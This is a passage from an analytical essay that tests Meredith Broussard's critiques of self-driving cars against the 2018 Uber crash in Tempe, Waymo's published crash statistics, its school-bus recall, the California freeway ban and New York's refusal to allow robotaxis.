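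Real driving also rarely offers two certain outcomes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises a 2016 paper by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who point out that a car deals with probabilities that change from moment to moment. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments for dismissing trolley problems, including the argument that such cases won't happen. He has a point, because a simplified case can test a principle even if no car ever meets it. It still doesn't follow that engineers must program an answer to the trolley problem before a car can drive safely, which is roughly what Broussard claims.

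The choice between occupants and bystanders still arises in ordinary settings, such as how hard to brake and how much room to leave a cyclist. The philosopher Patrick Lin, also cited in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, calls these moral choices because they determine how much risk each person on the road bears.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) measured this by running a route-planning program through 683 simulated traffic scenarios. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision. One version of the program minimised only the risk to its own car, another only the risk to others, and a third the average of the two. Compared with the first version, the third increased the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The second version did worst overall because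 it put so much risk on its own car. Real drivers would react to the car, but the other vehicles in the simulated T-junctions that the researchers describe did not, so the exact percentages may not apply on real streets. Somebody still has to choose which version a car runs, and a passenger would never notice the difference.

Uber's one-second pause was a setting of this kind. It spared the car's occupants, and anyone following close behind, from needless hard braking, but it left a pedestrian with less protection when the danger was real. The pause itself was a feature, but "a feature, not a bug" is wrong if it means that anyone at Uber decided Herzberg should die. Broussard's question about whom the technology serves is a good one to ask about the pause, and much better than asking what the car would do at an imaginary bus stop.

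### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Broussard distrusts the people who make these decisions. She writes that engineers get little training in ethics and that nothing ensures that choices made "in corporate office buildings" will match the collective good. The aftermath of the crash supports her second point.

A county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports that she received three years of supervised probation. She had broken a clear rule against using a phone, but she was the only person in these cases to receive a criminal sentence. No one was sentenced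 for designing the pause, switching off the Volvo's brakes or removing her colleague.

The additional ethics courses that Broussard seems to want might not have changed much. Uber's engineers needed someone outside the company to ask what would happen if the safety driver looked away, but nobody had that job. Arizona did not review safety plans before testing began, and companies could choose whether to send the federal government a safety self-assessment. The NTSB recommended making the self-assessments compulsory and having Arizona approve each company's plan for handling inattentive safety drivers. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* similarly argues that the trolley problem treats a matter as purely moral when it also needs political agreement and law.

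The crash also shows an advantage of software that Broussard doesn't mention. Investigators could see from its data what it had done to within a tenth of a second, and Uber could then change the software in every car. By December 2018 it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer paused before braking. Nobody can inspect or change human drivers' habits this way. But investigators need the company to hand over the data, as Uber did here.

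### Who cleans the car?

Broussard's social objections would apply even to a car that never crashed. In her Slate essay *The Dirty Truth Coming for Self-Driving Cars*, she describes how she and her son took two grocery bags of rubbish out of the family car after a five-hour drive, and wonders who would do that in a driverless taxi. She is also badly prone to motion sickness, and cites a 2015 report in which Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan calculated that 6% to 10% of American adults riding in self-driving cars would be motion sick often, usually or always.

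She concludes from this that at least one self-driving car in ten "will often contain someone who is experiencing motion sickness". With one adult in each car, the report's figures give one in ten at most. People with motion sickness also don't usually vomit in the car. The increase comes largely from drivers becoming passengers, who can't anticipate the car's movements and may be reading, whereas people who switch from ordinary taxis to robotaxis were already passengers.

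The companies gave Broussard little detail in their answers. An Uber designer declined to say what would happen if a passenger threw up. A spokeswoman said the company had not really explored it, since its cars still had safety drivers, but imagined sending the car to a depot for a person to clean. Waymo had hired the rental company Avis to look after its cars in Phoenix. Broussard expected results like Zipcar's, a car-sharing service whose customers complained of dirty cars.

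Broussard was right that drivers do a lot of unnoticed cleaning and that somebody has to be paid to take it over. This is a modest objection, because cleaning is a running cost that a service has good reason to pay: it can't sell rides in filthy cars for long. The cost is higher than the cleaner's wages, though, since a car that has to go to a depot for cleaning earns nothing on the way.

### The driver as a figure of authority

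In April 2019 Broussard wrote in Vox that people would find self-driving cars unthinkable in 50 years. Futurism's *Expert* summarises the essay. She had watched a Manhattan bus driver calm an agitated passenger, and she credited an "unspoken social contract" that gives the driver authority over the space. She argued that shared vehicles would feel less safe without someone in charge, especially for marginalised groups, and she did not want to be shut in a small space with "strange men".

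Futurism noted that she cited no studies, only her own experience. The argument is plausible for a driverless bus or a taxi shared by strangers. Staff watching by camera can speak to passengers, but they can't step between two of them. If a city had to put an attendant on every driverless bus, it would lose much of the saving from removing the driver.

A robotaxi hired by one person for a private trip is different because it contains no strange men, not even a driver. Broussard's own Slate essay criticised companies like Uber for caring more about their apps than about whether women passengers were harassed or assaulted, and Uber's ordinary rides had human drivers. Men outside the car can still be a danger, since a robotaxi has to stop for a man who stands in front of it and a woman inside can't ask a driver to reverse. The example of one calm bus driver isn't enough to show whether women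 are safer with a driver, which would require comparing the number of assaults per trip in cars with and without one.

### Her alternatives and the cost of delay

Broussard would rather have engineers help drivers than replace them. The Tempe crash is good evidence for her view, since the driver assistance that Uber had switched off would probably have saved Herzberg, or at least made the collision much less violent.

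She also proposes that carmakers install a device that blocks the driver's phone except for emergency calls. She writes that distracted driving kills more than 3,000 people a year in the United States, and that the share of drivers aged 16 to 24 visibly handling a device rose from 0.5% in 2006 to 4.9% in 2015. She says the device exists but won't make anyone rich. It might well have kept Vasquez's eyes on the road. But it would do nothing about drunk or exhausted drivers, and since 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate, preventing 3,000 deaths would reduce the total by only about 8%.

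Her third proposal is to spend more on public transport. In San Francisco she once had to let three packed trains go by before she could squeeze into one. She admits that improving public transport takes years and involves a lot of government bureaucracy, and she suspects that technologists avoid it for that reason.

The opposing argument is that waiting for a perfect self-driving car lets people die in the meantime. Loyola University Chicago cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that putting self-driving cars on the road once they are just 10% better than human drivers could save thousands of lives. Broussard's proposals don't answer this serious argument, because even with a phone blocker and better trains, people who make mistakes would still do most of the driving.

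But the argument depends on the car already being better than a human driver, which Broussard doubted. It could not justify Uber's testing in Tempe with a system that in some respects braked less capably than the one Uber had switched off. The two approaches can also be combined. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and left the Volvo's emergency braking on.

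## What happened to driverless cars between 2018 and 2026

In 2013 the bank Morgan Stanley projected that self-driving cars would reach full market penetration by 2026. Broussard doubted forecasts of this kind, and this one was far off. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, drove about 100 million miles without a driver in the first half of 2026. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at that pace Waymo drives about one of every 16,000 miles.

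### The companies that gave up

For several years the industry's failures seemed to support Broussard's critique. Uber sold its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in October 2022.

Cruise lasted longer. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but a person who had just run someone over would know not to do it, so this crash fits Broussard's edge-case argument better than Herzberg's death does. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

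The Uber and Cruise crashes don't fully explain why those programmes shut down, although *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says they were enough to end both. Uber was testing again nine months after Herzberg's death and kept the unit for two more years, and General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons for ending the Cruise programme. Argo closed without a comparable crash. These companies were spending billions on a product that earned almost nothing. Their failures support Broussard's view that the work was much harder than its promoters admitted, but they don't show that nobody would manage it.

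### Waymo's growth

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a total of 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. The total reached 271.3 million by June 2026.

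Ridership also grew. McKinsey's *‘The inflection point has arrived’* put the service at more than 250,000 paid rides a week in 2025, and Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, put it at more than half a million by November 2026.

All of these rides take place inside service areas that Waymo has chosen and mapped. In January 2025 the areas covered 315 square miles in Phoenix, 80 in Los Angeles and 55 in San Francisco, according to TidBITS's *Waymo Robotaxis Offer a Glimpse of the Future of Driving* (2025). Potter puts the current number of metropolitan areas at 15 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, while Aguilar Prieto (2026) puts it at 13 in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo expands by adding one limited area after another, which is how a level 4 service grows.

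### The crash record

Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places, which is 82% fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers start with police records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, and keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported, so the researchers raise the human rate to compensate. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, they count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, that is one crash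 but two crashed vehicles, so counting crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

The adjustment for unreported crashes is the easiest of these steps to question, because it is a national estimate and reporting varies by location. But without it the human rate would still be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink only from 82% to about 74%.

Waymo had already put the method through peer review. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, with an uncertainty range of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven crash types they studied.

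Those analyses come from Waymo, so the study by Teoh and colleagues matters more. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, and they handled unreported crashes differently. Until June 2025, companies had to tell the federal government even about scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. They decided that a reasonable person would or might have called about 22% of the 736 incidents. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

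The test is subjective, but human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. To erase the difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude nearly 140 of Waymo's crashes. They also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often, so much of the remaining danger to a Waymo comes from drivers behind it.

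The advantage is less certain in some cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Waymo's own figures put its injury crash rate in San Francisco 90% below that of human drivers. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but weighting by district probably explains part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including its quieter parts, although Waymo's cars spent much of their time in the dense centre.

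### What the crash record leaves out

Both analyses exclude freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo says the cities in its data get no appreciable snowfall, so its crash rate and the human one both cover almost no driving in snow. Snow was one of Broussard's better objections in 2018, and the 271 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta are not evidence against it.

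Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. This can't explain most of the difference, however, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by somewhat different versions of the car. Waymo groups all versions together because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober,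 attentive driver or a professional one would be harder to beat.

### The comparison with New York's drivers

In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and Open Plans, a New York advocacy group, tried to compare Waymo with professional drivers. According to Gothamist, they compared Waymo's national record since 2020 with the record of New York's Uber and Lyft drivers, and concluded that Waymo had 1.5 times as many crashes causing death or serious injury per mile.

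Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects to counting one of the crashes behind that number. On January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting in a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco when a person driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit another car in the line, killing one of its occupants, and that car bumped the Waymo. Miller calls this crash a third of the statistical case, which implies that the case rests on three crashes.

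Without this crash, the ratio would be 1.0 instead of 1.5. But it would be unfair to remove only this one, since New York's drivers must also sometimes get hit while standing still, and those crashes would have to be removed too. The bigger problem is the small number of crashes. With only three, chance alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so Waymo could be much safer than New York's drivers or much more dangerous.

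Waymo's data also cast doubt on the 1.5 ratio. They imply about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for ordinary drivers in its cities. If 0.01 were 1.5 times the rate of New York's Uber and Lyft drivers, those drivers would be about thirty times safer than ordinary ones. Professionals may well be safer, but a gap of that size suggests that the two sets of data don't count the same things. Gothamist reports that the researchers cite "data discrepancies" in the city's figures for serious crashes. By December 2026, the key takeaways in Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* no longer included the 1.5 ratio. In them, Open Plans called Waymo's early safety record "encouraging" and asked for more miles in more conditions.

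Open Plans is still right to want a comparison with professional drivers, since robotaxis in New York would mostly replace them. Waymo says there is no public data for that comparison.

### Too few miles to count deaths

The data are weakest on deaths, the outcome people care about most. At the 2023 American rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would bring about 3.4 deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022 and a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. That range would mean between 3.0 and 3.8 deaths over the same distance.

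If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as the average, chance alone would produce one death or none about 14% of the time, and six or more about 13% of the time. Luck could therefore make the cars look safer or more dangerous than they are. The national rate is also a poor match, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles for a firm comparison and doesn't report deaths separately.

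The evidence is stronger for serious injuries and deaths combined. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that wide.

### School buses and power cuts

Cars with a low crash rate can still behave badly in unusual situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after Texas officials documented at least 19 cases that school year in which its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, Fortune reported. In some cases, students were getting on or off. Waymo's cars have also driven into flooded streets and gotten in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. In 2026 the NTSB began investigating a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

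That same December, Waymos froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco when the power failed, Fortune reported. In 2026, about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis suddenly stopped on city streets in Wuhan, China, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic, and China suspended new robotaxi licences, according to a Semafor newsletter that the journalist Marc Gunther quoted on Substack.

Human drivers make more mistakes than driverless cars, but they rarely all make the same one at the same moment, as a fleet running one program can. Crash statistics don't capture the harm this can cause without a collision, such as when a stopped robotaxi holds up an ambulance.

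A stoppage can also strain remote assistance, the off-site staff who advise self-driving cars. When a Waymo encounters something its software can't interpret, it contacts a human agent, who might confirm, for example, that a lane is closed. The software still does the driving. This works well if only a few cars need help at once, but a power cut that darkens traffic lights across a city could cause many cars to request help from the same staff.

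Reimer thinks this arrangement makes the cars "highly automated" but not autonomous. Waymo replies that an outside audit found its remote assistance consistent with industry best practices. The label hardly matters for passenger safety, since the crash record already reflects any help from staff. It matters more for Broussard's argument, because she had said that designers must plan for people to handle edge cases, and Waymo did so.

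### The freeway ban

Waymo began taking passengers onto California's freeways in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter. The recall covered almost 3,900 cars. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

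The changes didn't solve the problem. On November 5 three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesman quoted in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) calls the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company again stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, and the ban will last until it can show it has fixed the fault.

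Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it is no defence here. Construction zones are an ordinary part of driving, like the jaywalkers in Tempe. They are hard for a car that relies on a stored map, because the closure appears after the company has made the map, and the car has to follow the cones instead. Waymo changed its cars after May, but they went on making the same kind of mistake. This also weakens one of the main arguments for software drivers, that a company can correct a mistake in every car at once.

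### New York says no

Broussard teaches in New York, where no robotaxi service operates. Waymo had a permit to test there with a safety driver at the wheel, but Mayor Zohran Mamdani let it expire in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul also withdrew a proposal to allow driverless passenger services in the rest of the state, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

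The case against robotaxis in New York rests largely on traffic. The city's Uber and Lyft cars drive 0.49 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.71 for Waymo in California. At Waymo's rate, each passenger mile in New York would take 1.71 miles of driving instead of 1.49, about 15% more. Open Plans expects the gap to be wider in practice, because a robotaxi that can't find parking in New York has to keep moving. The two figures come from different places, though, and Waymo might drive fewer empty miles in a city with so many people looking for a ride. The traffic objection would still hold if the cars never crashed, and Open Plans' remedies include fees on robotaxis and more attention to automated public transport.

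That is close to Broussard's preference for spending on trains and buses. She appears to have made no public statement about robotaxis since her 2019 essays, when Waymo had not yet opened its driverless service to the public.
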